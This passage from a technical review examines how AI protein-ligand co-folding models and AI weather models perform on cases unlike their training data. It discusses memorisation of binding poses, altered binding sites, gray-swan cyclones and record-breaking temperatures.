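All four models did worse as similarity fell, with AlphaFold 3 slightly ahead of the others. In the least familiar group, with similarity below 20, *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) measured a 28.9% success rate for AlphaFold 3 on 90 ligands. PoseBusters roughly represents the familiar end, since 87% of its complexes have a similarity above 50. To reach 81% overall, AlphaFold 3 would have needed to pass on at least 78% of these complexes, even if it had passed on all the others. The comparison is approximate because PoseBusters has the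 easier pass mark and the version of AlphaFold 3 tested on it had an earlier training cutoff.

Škrinjar and colleagues gave a docking program the experimental structure of each protein with the ligand removed, and it did about equally well at every level of similarity. This suggests that the unfamiliar poses are not physically unusual, and that unfamiliar complexes are not simply harder for any method. The test is idealised, however, because nobody has the bound structure of the protein before solving the complex.

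The models mainly had trouble with new poses in familiar pockets. Even at a similarity of 30 to 40, the average test protein shared more than 60% of its sequence with its closest match, and most predictions got the shape of the pocket roughly right. Most of the successes at low similarity involved ligands with more than 100 close analogues in the training data, such as relatives of amino acids and nucleotides, but few drug-like molecules have that many analogues.

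In the more familiar groups, a crude method came close to AlphaFold 3 when judged by distance alone. It took the most similar training complex, laid the new ligand over the old one and adjusted the result to remove clashes. The method had an advantage because the training complex was chosen for its closeness to the right answer, but its success shows that copying would be enough to pass many of the familiar cases.

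Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the models largely memorise poses. The fall in success is strong evidence that accuracy depends on similarity, but weaker evidence about the cause. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) points out that the benchmark measures how similar the true pose is to the training data, not how similar the predicted pose is. The paper proposes scoring each predicted pose by its similarity to the nearest training ligand. A wrong pose that closely matches a training ligand would be a sign of copying, while one that matches none would need another explanation.

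### How the mix of cases changes the average

A program's overall success rate depends on what share of the test complexes are familiar. Suppose program A succeeds on 80% of familiar complexes and 25% of unfamiliar ones, and program B on 75% and 45%. If 87% of the complexes in a test set are familiar, A's overall rate is 0.87 × 80% + 0.13 × 25%, or about 73%. The same calculation gives about 71% for B, so A scores higher overall even though B succeeds on more of the unfamiliar complexes.

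| Share of familiar complexes | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| 87%, as in PoseBusters | 73% | 71% |
| 75%, as in Runs N' Poses | 66% | 68% |
| 20%, in a project on new chemistry | 36% | 51% |

Both programs are the same in every row. A chemist who chose between them by their PoseBusters average would pick A, although B is much better for the project.

The average can also rise because the training data grow. If a later version of A were trained on more structures, some of the unfamiliar test complexes would become familiar. Its score on the same test could go from 66% to 73% while its success rate on each kind of complex stayed the same. Something similar happened with Boltz-2, which had a training cutoff almost two years later than Boltz-1's and more than 25,000 additional training entries. Škrinjar and colleagues found that the extra data moved more complexes into the familiar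 groups but did not seem to help with those that remained unfamiliar.

Sorting the cases by similarity solves the problem of mixing familiar and unfamiliar ones, but it leaves few cases at the unfamiliar end. A version of Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* benchmark that excludes very common ligands has 477 complexes with a similarity of 80 or more and only 76 below 20.

### New ligands in a well-studied pocket

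Drug projects often test hundreds of molecules on one protein. In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) used previously unpublished crystal structures to test predictions of how 551 ligands bind to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. For the 489 that were clear enough to score, AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed the ligand within 2 ångströms of its position in the crystal structure about 70% of the time, compared with 53% for Boltz-2 and 40% for a docking program. AlphaFold 3's errors were not meaningfully related to how closely a ligand resembled the nearest one in the training data.

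Kim and colleagues measured similarity by comparing the ligands' chemical structures, whereas Runs N' Poses compares how ligands sit in the pocket. This difference may explain why their success seems to conflict with Runs N' Poses, since comparing chemical structures misses cases where molecules with quite different structures fill the same space. The pocket was also familiar, since up to 326 of the group's earlier Mac1 structures were public before the training cutoffs, and the new ligands fell into only four main chemical families. The result supports using these models on new molecules for a well-studied pocket, which is a common task, but not on new pockets.

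The models also placed ligands correctly without predicting how the protein adapts to them. In 20 of the crystal structures, a loop of the protein had swung open by about 8 ångströms, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these changes.

### Altering the binding site

To test models, Masters and colleagues changed known complexes so that the ligand should no longer bind, rather than looking for unfamiliar complexes. If a model predicts the pose from the forces between the atoms, its prediction should change too.

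Their main example was CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. They replaced the 11 residues whose side chains lie closest to ATP, then ran AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1, Chai-1 and an older model, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, on the altered sequence. To check their expectations, they simulated the motion of the atoms and recorded how often ATP was in the binding site.

| Residues around ATP | Bound in simulation | Where the four models put ATP |
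|---|---|---|
| Original | 61% | In the site, as in the experiment |
| All glycine, which has no side chain | 42% | In the site, in much the same pose |
| All phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water | 0% | Wholly in the site for two models, shifted but still near it for the others |
| Each replaced by one of opposite size and polarity | 0% | Still in the site, often overlapping with the protein |

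The glycine version is weak evidence against the models, because ATP also stayed in place much of the time in the simulation. The other two versions are stronger evidence. CDK2 with ATP was in the training data, but the researchers found the same behaviour in MEK1, another enzyme, bound to an inhibitor that none of the models had been trained on. Three of the four models put the inhibitor in almost the same pose regardless of how the binding site had been changed.

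They then made the same three kinds of change to 285 complexes from a standard docking test set and ran AlphaFold 3 on all of them. More than half of the poses that had been correct for the original protein stayed the same after each kind of change. These complexes date from 2016 or earlier, so AlphaFold 3 was probably trained on most of them.

Masters and colleagues suggest that the alignment explains much of why the model gives almost the same answer after a few residues are replaced. The replacements barely affect the search for related sequences, so the model receives almost the same alignment as before. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* also reports that AlphaFold 3's predicted structures hardly change in response to damaging mutations. According to the paper, this insensitivity will probably matter most for unfamiliar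 cases and for judging the effects of mutations.

Results were more mixed when Masters and colleagues changed the ligand. They added methyl groups to glucose, which should push it out of its enzyme. AlphaFold 3 moved the glucose away gradually, Boltz-1 kept it close to the original site, and Chai-1 moved it out after the first methyl group. The researchers count Chai-1's response as the expected one, but in their own simulation glucose stayed bound 81% of the time with one methyl group and only 6% with two. Chai-1 may therefore have been right about the heavily altered ligands for the wrong reason.

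### Whether altered proteins make a fair test

The altered proteins are very unnatural inputs. Evolution does not fill a working pocket with 11 phenylalanines, and the Protein Data Bank contains structures of molecules that do bind, so a model trained on it had little from which to learn when a ligand would not bind. One reviewer, in the published *Peer Review File*, called the failure "perhaps unsurprising" for that reason. Another objected that no experimental evidence showed that the altered proteins had lost their ligands, and that the models' confidence had dropped on the altered versions. The researchers responded by adding the 285 complexes. Among predictions with a confidence above 80, AlphaFold 3 placed the ligand in its original pose for 78% of the unaltered proteins and for 42% to 52% of the altered ones.

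Simpler physical methods were also inconclusive. In their reply, the researchers reported that a quick energy estimate gave tighter binding for ATP in the site packed with phenylalanine than in the original. A docking program also found nearly the original pose for some heavily altered ligands. But both methods started from the structures the co-folding models predicted, in which the protein already left room for the ligand.

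Nobody has solved the structures of the altered complexes, so the test cannot supply an error rate, and it does not measure how often AlphaFold 3 is wrong about natural proteins. But the results are good evidence that the model has not learned the physics of binding, so they weaken one reason to expect it to handle new chemistry.

Kim and colleagues avoided the objection about unnatural inputs by using three unmodified proteins and 2,340 real molecules that laboratories had tested for binding, 653 of which bound. They asked whether AlphaFold 3's confidence in its predicted pose could separate the binders from the rest. The AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing, was 0.56, 0.61 and 0.46 for the three proteins. Docking scores reached AUCs between 0.71 and 0.79, although docking had also been used to select most of the molecules, which may have affected the comparison. Boltz-2, which has a separate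 part that predicts how strongly a ligand binds, did better than docking on one protein, about as well on another and worse on the third. Good performance at predicting the poses of known ligands therefore did not translate into good performance at finding new ones.

### Later models and who can test them

In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of Google DeepMind, announced IsoDDE and reported that it more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the least familiar complexes in Runs N' Poses (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). The trade report *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine* gives the figures as 50% for IsoDDE and 23.3% for AlphaFold 3. The group contains 80 to 90 ligands, so the 50% rate is uncertain by ten or eleven percentage points in either direction. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, although at that rate IsoDDE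 would still fail on half of these ligands.

Isomorphic has not released IsoDDE, so outsiders cannot repeat the test or run the model on complexes of their choice. They also cannot see its training data, so they cannot be sure which complexes are unfamiliar to it. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, Mohammed AlQuraishi, who works on open versions of AlphaFold, calls it a major advance but says "we know nothing of the details". Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals noted that Isomorphic had sought access to drug companies' private structures, and that nobody outside knows how much these contributed. Gabriele Corso, a developer of Boltz-2, doubts that private data were essential, because his team is still making gains with public data.

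Success rates also depend on whether poses with impossible geometry count as failures. In a comparison from the company's report, cited by Goddard and Croll (2026), counting them as failures lowers AlphaFold 3's success rate from 42% to 13% but Boltz-2's only from 38% to 34%, which puts Boltz-2 ahead. Škrinjar and colleagues had found a smaller effect. About 70% of successful poses across their four models passed the geometry checks, and the share was roughly the same for familiar and unfamiliar complexes. Boltz-1x, a version of Boltz-1 that uses physical rules to steer each prediction, removes most of these faults but has no better success rate on unfamiliar complexes.

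Open models can be checked more directly. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) introduced OpenDDE, which matches IsoDDE's reported accuracy on several benchmarks. Its developers concentrated on complexes between proteins and warned that performance on these is little evidence of performance on small molecules. The test of 90 unfamiliar ligands in *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* supports their warning. OpenDDE passed on 15.6% of them, compared with 28.9% for AlphaFold 3 and 27.8% for ESMFold2.

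Results reported on Runs N' Poses do not always cover the same complexes. *BioEmu2* (2026), which tests a successor to BioEmu, excludes 584 of the benchmark's complexes because laboratories deposited the structures before the training cutoff, even though the archive released them later. It also omits AlphaFold 3 from the comparison for licensing reasons.

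## Storms stronger than any in the training data

Meteorologists can test how a model handles storms stronger than any in its training data without waiting for a record-breaking storm. They can remove the strongest known storms from the data, retrain the model and test it on storms like the ones they removed, much as the OpenFold researchers did with protein folds.

Tropical cyclones, called hurricanes in the Atlantic and typhoons in the Western Pacific, suit this kind of test. Forecasters rank the stronger ones from Category 1 to Category 5 by wind speed. They also measure strength by the air pressure at the storm's centre, which is lower in stronger storms. Average pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hectopascals (hPa). Climate scientists use the term "gray swan" for an event that is physically possible but more extreme than any on record.

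### Retraining a model without strong storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran the test in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They used FourCastNet, an early deterministic AI model that is public and takes fairly little compute to train. They made five training sets from ERA5's snapshots of the atmosphere for 1979 to 2015.

| Version | Snapshots removed from the training data |
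|---|---|
| Full | None |
| No strong storms | All with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, which is roughly Category 3 and above |
| Random removal | The same number, chosen at random from those without strong storms |
| No strong Western Pacific storms | Those with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical Western Pacific |
| No strong North Atlantic storms | Those with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

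The random-removal version is a control. Removing every snapshot with even one strong storm anywhere in the tropics shrank the training data by a quarter, so the model might have done badly only because it had less to learn from. The random-removal version has equally little data and the same mix of seasons, but it keeps every strong storm. Any difference between the two must therefore come from the strong storms.

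Training also starts from random numbers, which can affect the result, so the researchers trained each version five times. Each of the 25 models took about a week on four graphics processors.

The researchers tested the models on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 was below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. They call these storms Category 5, although more storms actually reached that category, because ERA5 underestimates cyclone strength. They forecast each storm from two starting points, one day before its pressure fell to 988 hPa and one day after. With 51 slightly different initial states, 20 storms and five training runs, each version made 5,100 forecasts per starting point.

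The full and random-removal versions both forecast the fall in pressure fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. The version without strong storms did much worse. When it started from the weaker phase, the forecast storm strengthened for about a day, then strengthened much more slowly, and its pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When it started from a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken. None of its forecasts realistically reached the lowest pressures observed. A few reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

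In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 140 kilometres per hour in a day. The version trained on the full data and the version trained with data removed at random each produced 255 forecasts, and nearly all of them predicted that the storm's pressure would fall below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every forecast from the version trained without strong storms predicted that Lee would weaken and then slowly strengthen again, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for five days. A forecaster using that version would have seen an ordinary Category 3 storm and no sign that the forecast was wrong.

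The usual scores did not reveal the problem either. The version trained without strong storms matched the full and random-removal versions on global weather, tropical weather, and Category 1 and 2 storms. It also predicted the tracks of Category 5 storms about as well as the full version. A cyclone's track depends mostly on the large-scale winds around it, which are not rare.

This is strong evidence that FourCastNet needs examples of strong storms to forecast them. However, the test involved a large step, from Category 2 at most to Category 5. The model passed its tropical limit of 988 hPa by about 8 hPa but needed to pass it by at least 18, so the experiment does not rule out a model forecasting a storm slightly stronger than those in its training data. The result is indirect evidence about storms that would break today's records, because it comes from an artificial limit and forecasters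 have to assume that a model trained on the full record would behave similarly at the real one.

### Which other storms help

The reduced training data still included some pressures below 988 hPa. The researchers removed them only in the tropics, and winter storms at middle latitudes often have pressures as low as those of a Category 5 cyclone. These examples did not help, probably because the two kinds of storm work differently. A tropical cyclone draws its energy from heat released when water vapour condenses, and its winds are strongest near the centre. A mid-latitude storm grows from the contrast between warm and cold air, and it can have a very low pressure with only moderate winds. A network that learned how wind and pressure develop in mid-latitude storms would have learned the wrong pattern for tropical cyclones.

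Training on strong tropical cyclones from a different ocean did help. The versions trained without strong storms from one basin predicted that every Category 5 storm tested there would intensify, and for many of these storms the forecast pressure fell well below 970 hPa. The Western Pacific is the harder of the two tests because it accounted for about 51% of the snapshots removed from the version trained without any strong storms, compared with about 9% for the North Atlantic. Even so, the version trained without strong Western Pacific storms did about as well as the full version on 3 of the 13 test storms there. It did worse on the other 10, possibly because it had fewer strong storms to learn from.

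These versions also had more training data than the version without any strong storms, but that probably does not explain their success, because in the control, removing a quarter of the data at random did no harm. The result surprised Sun and colleagues because the input data implicitly contain each storm's location, so the network could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

### Winds that do not match the pressure

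One possible explanation for the failure is that FourCastNet had not learned the physics of a cyclone. Sun and colleagues tested this with gradient-wind balance, a relationship that holds approximately in real cyclones above the layer where friction with the surface matters. Low pressure at the centre pulls air inwards, while the centrifugal force and the Coriolis force, which comes from the Earth's rotation, push it outwards. In balance,

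g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here Z is the height at which the pressure falls to a chosen value, r is the distance from the storm's centre, V is the speed of the wind circling the storm, g is the acceleration due to gravity and f is the strength of the Coriolis effect at that latitude. The left-hand side depends only on the pressure pattern, so solving the equation for V gives the wind speed that the pattern would support.

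At 20 degrees latitude and 50 kilometres from the storm's centre, a balanced wind of 50 metres per second requires geopotential height (Z) to rise outwards by about 5.4 metres per kilometre. If Z rises by only 1.4 metres per kilometre, the balanced wind is about 25 metres per second. A forecast that combines the stronger wind with the gentler slope is physically inconsistent.

The Category 5 storms in ERA5 satisfied the balance at all distances, but forecasts from both the full version and the one without strong storms did not satisfy it within about 200 kilometres of the centre. The wind calculated from the pressure had roughly the right maximum speed, but the maximum was too far from the centre. Any difference between the two versions was within the range of uncertainty.

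The full version could therefore forecast the central pressure of a Category 5 storm fairly well without reproducing one of the storm's basic balances of forces, so the missing balance is unlikely to be why the other version failed. Sun and colleagues doubt that enforcing this balance would be enough for a model to produce storms stronger than those in its training data, although researchers often propose building physical laws into AI models to improve their forecasts of extremes.

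### The Dubai storm of April 2024

An AI model might correctly forecast a locally unprecedented event through extrapolation or translocation. Extrapolation means applying what it learned from weaker or simpler cases to ones beyond its training range. Translocation means relying on training examples of physically similar events of comparable strength from other places. The cyclone experiment showed translocation between ocean basins but no substantial extrapolation.

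The two can be hard to tell apart when nobody has retrained the model. For the Dubai storm, Sun and colleagues compared rainfall forecasts from two deterministic models, GraphCast and FuXi, with ERA5. They averaged the rain over a 100-by-100-kilometre square around the city.

| Source | Highest 12-hour rainfall around Dubai |
|---|---|
| ERA5, 1979 to 2021 | 33 mm |
| ERA5, 16 April 2024 | 60 mm |
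| GraphCast, five days ahead | 55 mm |
| GraphCast, eight days ahead | about 41 mm |
| FuXi, five days ahead | about 25 mm |
| FuXi, one day ahead | 44 mm |

GraphCast's forecast was probably not a successful extrapolation, nor FuXi's five-day forecast a failure to extrapolate, though both look that way when judged only by the local record.

FuXi's one-day forecast was well above 33 mm, so the model could exceed the local maximum. Sun and colleagues blame most of the shortfall at five days on smoothing. Networks learn large-scale patterns more easily than small ones, and a forecast that puts a small patch of heavy rain in slightly the wrong place is penalised twice, once for the rain it missed and once for the rain that never fell. FuXi's developers trained it to keep errors low up to 15 days ahead, when small features are unpredictable, which favours smoothing them away. Its rain maps lose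 much more fine detail with time than GraphCast's do.

Three pieces of evidence support translocation in GraphCast's forecast. First, even with tropical cyclones excluded, many storms of the same type elsewhere between 20 and 50 degrees north had brought at least as much rain, up to 126 mm in 12 hours. The moisture flow, unprecedented at Dubai, was also not unusual among those storms. Second, the researchers calculated how much a small change in the weather at each point on the globe would alter GraphCast's forecast of rain in Dubai six hours later. Nearby points had the most effect, but points from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific had some. Third, FourCastNet had translocated in the basin experiment.

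Only the basin experiment is direct evidence of translocation, because the researchers changed the training data and measured the effect. For Dubai, translocation is an inference. GraphCast could have learned from the similar storms in its training data, but their presence doesn't show that it did. The sensitivity map is weaker support than it may seem, since it shows which inputs affect a forecast but not which past storms shaped the network. A network that applied the same rules at every point could learn from storms in other regions even if each forecast used only local weather. To settle the question, researchers would have to remove the similar storms and retrain GraphCast, which Sun and colleagues considered too expensive.

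They also looked for extrapolation in five of the heaviest rainstorms of this type between 2020 and 2023, each with 90 to 100 mm of rain in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm, although its training data contained heavier rain than these storms produced. If a model underestimates rare events within its training range, there is little reason to expect it to succeed beyond that range. But smoothing also affects these forecasts and, as the researchers acknowledge, could be hiding some ability to extrapolate.

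The Dubai storm was also easier to forecast than its rarity suggests. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* that ECMWF's physics-based ensemble gave a signal of extreme rain about ten days ahead. ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, picked up the signal one to two days later. The large-scale weather pattern that drove the storm was unusually predictable, but the exact location of the heaviest rain stayed uncertain. Even in the last forecast before the storm, individual ensemble members predicted between 20 and almost 200 mm for the city in 24 hours.

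A forecast can also score well against gridded data that misses much of the rain that fell. Dubai Airport measured 144 mm in 24 hours, but ECMWF's gridded estimate for the city was 48 mm. GraphCast came close to ERA5's average over a large grid square, which is not the same as predicting the flood at the airport.

### Where newer models put the storm

Newer models such as GenCast and FGN are probabilistic, so their training encourages less averaging over possible outcomes than that of FourCastNet, GraphCast or FuXi. This should make extreme storms less likely to disappear from their forecasts. Probabilistic training alone would not solve the problem that Sun and colleagues found, because the full and random-removal versions of FourCastNet had the same design as the version that failed and still produced very strong storms.

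The broadest recent test, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, October 2026), compared AI models with the IFS ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones that reached hurricane strength, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. It scored the forecast location by turning the ensemble members' positions into a smooth probability map and looking up the value at the storm's true position. This rewards a forecast for recognising two possible paths, whereas the average of the two may lie where no member puts the storm.

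FGN assigned the true position a higher probability than the IFS ensemble did for about 90% of the 2025 storms, and GenCast did so for 78%. The comparison covers only 41 of the 53 storms, because the researchers required at least ten members of every model to contain a recognisable version of the storm at five or more of the same forecast times. For 2021 to 2023, they used a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5, which did better than the IFS ensemble for a smaller share of storms, 68% of 106. The test included only storms that formed, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

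FGN was also better at placing the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure within the storm. But both FGN and GenCast underestimated peak winds in forecasts for the first several days, while the IFS ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. DeepMind used HRES-fc0, which has stronger storms than ERA5, for the last stage of training, but the AI models' wind speeds were still closer to those in ERA5. Chalumeau and colleagues suggest that the earlier training on ERA5 still influences the models, but their comparison cannot prove this.

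They also checked whether stronger winds went with lower pressures, as they should. The rank correlation was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in HRES-fc0. This is encouraging, but the test is easier than gradient-wind balance because it compares only one wind speed and one pressure per storm at each time. A model could pass it and still put the strongest winds at the wrong distance from the centre.

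### Forecasting how strong a storm will be

A model can make ordinary hurricanes too weak for reasons other than a lack of strong examples. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that AIFS had such large errors in storm strength in 2025 that a simple forecast based on past averages would have done better. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* compared ways of training such a model and found that the weakness depended partly on the last stage of training. Training on chains of several forecast steps improved the tracks but made the storms far too weak. Further training without the chains kept most of the gain in track accuracy and produced forecasts of strength that were comparable to those of ECMWF's physics-based model, and better beyond 36 hours.

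In August 2026, ECMWF also introduced a second, smaller machine-learning system that learns the errors AIFS tends to make in storm strength and corrects the finished forecasts. On storms from 2025, which were not in its training data, the corrected forecasts performed about as well as the leading systems, according to ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*. Lowry notes that the correction does not yet cover the AI ensembles that hurricane forecasters rely on more.

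Google DeepMind instead gave its model better examples of strong storms. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which uses the same method as FGN. Its developers trained it on ECMWF's gridded data and a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, in which experts recorded each storm's position, maximum wind, central pressure and size. At each step, the model predicts the next state of the atmosphere and, on separate maps, the location and strength of cyclones. It can therefore report a realistic maximum wind even when the winds on its ordinary weather map are too weak.

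For each test year, the developers retrained the model on data through the end of the previous year. For 2023 and 2024, its five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by an average of 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for the IFS ensemble and 335 for GenCast. Its three-day forecasts of maximum wind were 3.75 knots (about 7 kilometres per hour) more accurate than those of HAFS, a high-resolution physics-based model that the US government built for hurricanes.

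WeatherNext Cyclones also did better on rapid intensification, a rise of at least 30 knots in a storm's maximum wind in 24 hours. The score is the number of correct warnings divided by the total of correct warnings, false alarms and missed events. WeatherNext Cyclones reached 0.5, and the previous best was just under 0.3. A score of 0.5 could come from 20 correct warnings, 10 false alarms and 10 misses, so even the best model is still often wrong about these events.

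In the published *Peer Review File*, one referee pointed out that comparing the average of an ensemble with a single run such as HAFS gives the average an advantage. Another noted that the main test counts only cases in which every model predicted the storm, which can favour a cautious model that misses many storms but does well on the few it predicts.

Results from live forecasting do not depend on the developers' choice of test. Lowry reports that by 6 September in the 2026 season, DeepMind's model had beaten the US National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts by as much as 30% at five days. It was only about as accurate as the official forecasts on storm strength, and a method that combines several models and corrects their biases beat both. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center and a co-author of the paper on WeatherNext Cyclones, supplied the figures. Meszaros (2026),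 in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, describes how in October the model correctly predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would strike the western Florida Panhandle, when conventional models showed it heading for Louisiana.

### What the new results say about unprecedented storms

Alet and colleagues write that their results "challenge the conventional view that machine learning performs poorly on extreme events". The results challenge that view for extreme storms that have precedents. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) credits the model with helping the National Hurricane Center forecast Hurricane Melissa's rapid intensification and its landfall in Jamaica in 2025. By then, the training data included decades of other very strong cyclones from every ocean.

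The success of DeepMind's model is consistent with the failure of FourCastNet. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from FourCastNet's training data, its forecasts of such storms became much worse. DeepMind's forecasts improved after it added more accurate records of strong storms. Both results suggest that these models depend on examples of strong storms, and neither the DeepMind evaluation nor the one by Chalumeau and colleagues tested a model trained without them. The reported averages cover storms of all strengths, so they mainly describe ordinary cyclones. To learn whether a modern probabilistic model can extrapolate, researchers could remove the strongest storms from both of DeepMind's data sources, retrain the model and test it on Category 5 storms. Google DeepMind has published the code, which should make this experiment easier for other groups.

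Without such a test, a physical explanation of the model's skill would give some reason to trust it on stronger storms, but no complete explanation exists yet. WeatherNext Cyclones works with data on a 28-kilometre grid, and a smaller version does well on an even coarser 111-kilometre grid, although meteorologists had thought that accurate forecasts of strength required a detailed simulation of the storm's core. Google DeepMind calls the reason for this skill an open research question. One referee described the strength forecast as a diagnosis from the large-scale weather, because the predicted strength does not feed back into the next step of the forecast. If the referee is right, the model relies on a learned link between a storm's surroundings and its maximum wind, and nobody has tested whether that link holds for storms stronger than any on record.

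Another referee raised a risk of translocation, that the model might wrongly apply what it learned in the North Atlantic, where records are plentiful and reliable, to cyclones in the Indian Ocean. The basin experiment suggests that such transfer usually helps, but the experiment covered only two oceans.

### Making stronger storms to learn from

If AI models need examples of stronger storms, researchers could try to supply synthetic ones. Giving rare events more weight in training does not help when the training data contains no storms that strong. Sun and colleagues also doubt that generative AI can supply them, since nobody has shown that it produces realistic extremes beyond its own training data. They consider physics-based simulations more promising.

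Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, tried a related approach with NeuralGCM, a model that solves the equations of atmospheric motion and uses a neural network to correct for processes it cannot resolve. They started from the weather of 22 September 2022, when Hurricane Fiona was moving north over the Atlantic. A computer search then made 1,000 slight adjustments to those initial conditions to produce the deepest possible storm near the US East Coast two days later. In the resulting forecast, Fiona turned west and merged with a weather system from higher latitudes, and its central pressure fell to 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Hurricane Sandy, which devastated the same coast in 2012. A rerun from the adjusted conditions on a finer grid produced a slightly weaker storm, at 929 hPa.

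The method shows that a storm is possible in the model but not how likely it is. When Hakim and Agrawal made 1,000 random changes to the initial conditions, all of similar size, none produced a comparable storm. The system that merged with the hurricane was also about as cold as the coldest on record there for the time of year.

The storms would need improvement before they could serve as training examples for hurricane forecasts. The search used a grid with points roughly 300 kilometres apart, too coarse to represent a hurricane's core. In the unaltered forecast, Fiona's central pressure was mostly between 985 and 990 hPa, about 50 hPa higher than the real storm's 930 to 935. An AI model trained on such storms could learn how a hurricane merges with another weather system, but the hurricanes it learned from would be too weak.

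## Record heat, cold and wind, and the dispute over how to score them

Very strong cyclones are rare, but temperature and wind records are broken somewhere on land almost every day. Researchers can therefore test a weather model on unprecedented heat, cold or wind by collecting the records set in a given year and scoring the model's forecasts for those places and times. Several groups did this in 2026 and reached opposite conclusions about whether AI or physics-based models forecast records better. Much of the disagreement comes from how they scored the forecasts.

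### A test set of broken records

Zhang and colleagues published the first global test of this kind in *Science Advances* in April 2026. They divided the world's land, excluding Antarctica, into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and highest wind speed in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017. Any later value beyond one of these limits counted as a record. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

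These events are not independent, since one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells. They also include days few people would call extreme. Each month has its own limit, so a mild January day is a heat record if no earlier January day in that cell was as warm.

The test compared HRES with three deterministic AI models: GraphCast, Fuxi and Huawei's Pangu-Weather. Across all cases in 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES, except in Pangu-Weather's temperature forecasts. In record-breaking cases alone, HRES had the smallest errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in forecasts for the next few days and shrank beyond five days.

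The AI models forecast fewer records than ERA5 contains, and their forecasts were usually too cool for hot records and too warm for cold ones. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a value broke the old record. HRES's errors grew much less, and for cold records they hardly grew at all. Zhang and colleagues write that the AI models behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme local value in the training data. They take this as strong evidence of a structural problem with extrapolation.

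Zhang and colleagues tested only deterministic models, but they expected probabilistic models to have similar trouble because those models learn from the same ERA5 data. In slides from May 2026, they described their evaluation of probabilistic models as ongoing. Headlines left out the restriction to deterministic models, including that of Dumé's (2026) report for Physics World, *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events*.

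### How the result held up in their own checks

HRES stayed ahead when Zhang and colleagues used 2018 instead of 2020, looked at seasons and climate zones separately, kept only the largest record in each cell and month, or replaced the calendar month with a moving 31-day window. The result therefore does not depend on one unusual year or on the exact definition of a record.

A more serious concern is that the main comparison scored the AI models against ERA5 but HRES against HRES-fc0. As a check, HRES and the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were all scored against HRES-fc0. By that reference, 2020 had 170,136 heat records, 109,155 cold records and 338,235 wind records, more than six times as many wind records as in ERA5. HRES again had the smallest errors.

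This check has two weaknesses as evidence about extrapolation. HRES-fc0 comes from the same physics-based model as HRES, so it may favour HRES. DeepMind had also fine-tuned operational GraphCast on HRES-fc0 data from 2016 to 2021, so its training data included the records from the test year, 2020. It still underestimated them, so a failure to extrapolate cannot be the whole explanation.

Zhang and colleagues also selected cases by the forecasts instead of the outcomes. When both HRES and operational GraphCast forecast a record, HRES had smaller errors, though there were far fewer such cases. They also measured precision, the share of forecast records that really happened, and recall, the share of actual records that a model forecast. Before measuring these, they shifted each model's forecasts up or down by various amounts, which could correct a model that merely forecast records too rarely.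 HRES had higher precision than GraphCast at the same recall. This is the paper's best evidence that HRES forecasts contained better information about records, although the main version of this test also scored each model against its own reference.

### Why a perfect average looks too low

In October 2026, Van Velthoven and colleagues argued that much of the AI models' apparent shortfall could come from how Zhang and colleagues selected the cases. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) made the same argument that month. Deterministic AI models trained on squared error forecast roughly the average of the possible outcomes. If researchers keep only the cases that turned out extreme, even a perfect average will look too low.

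Suppose that, given everything a forecaster can know today, the temperature in a town three days from now follows a normal distribution with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 38 °C, and over many such days its errors average zero. The days that turn out hotter than 40 °C make up about 16% of the total and average 41.05 °C, so judged on those days alone, the forecast looks 3.05 degrees too low. The 2.3% of days above 42 °C average 42.75 °C, which makes the forecast look 4.75 degrees too low.

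For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a threshold t, the formula is

shortfall = σ × φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)), where a = (t − μ)/σ

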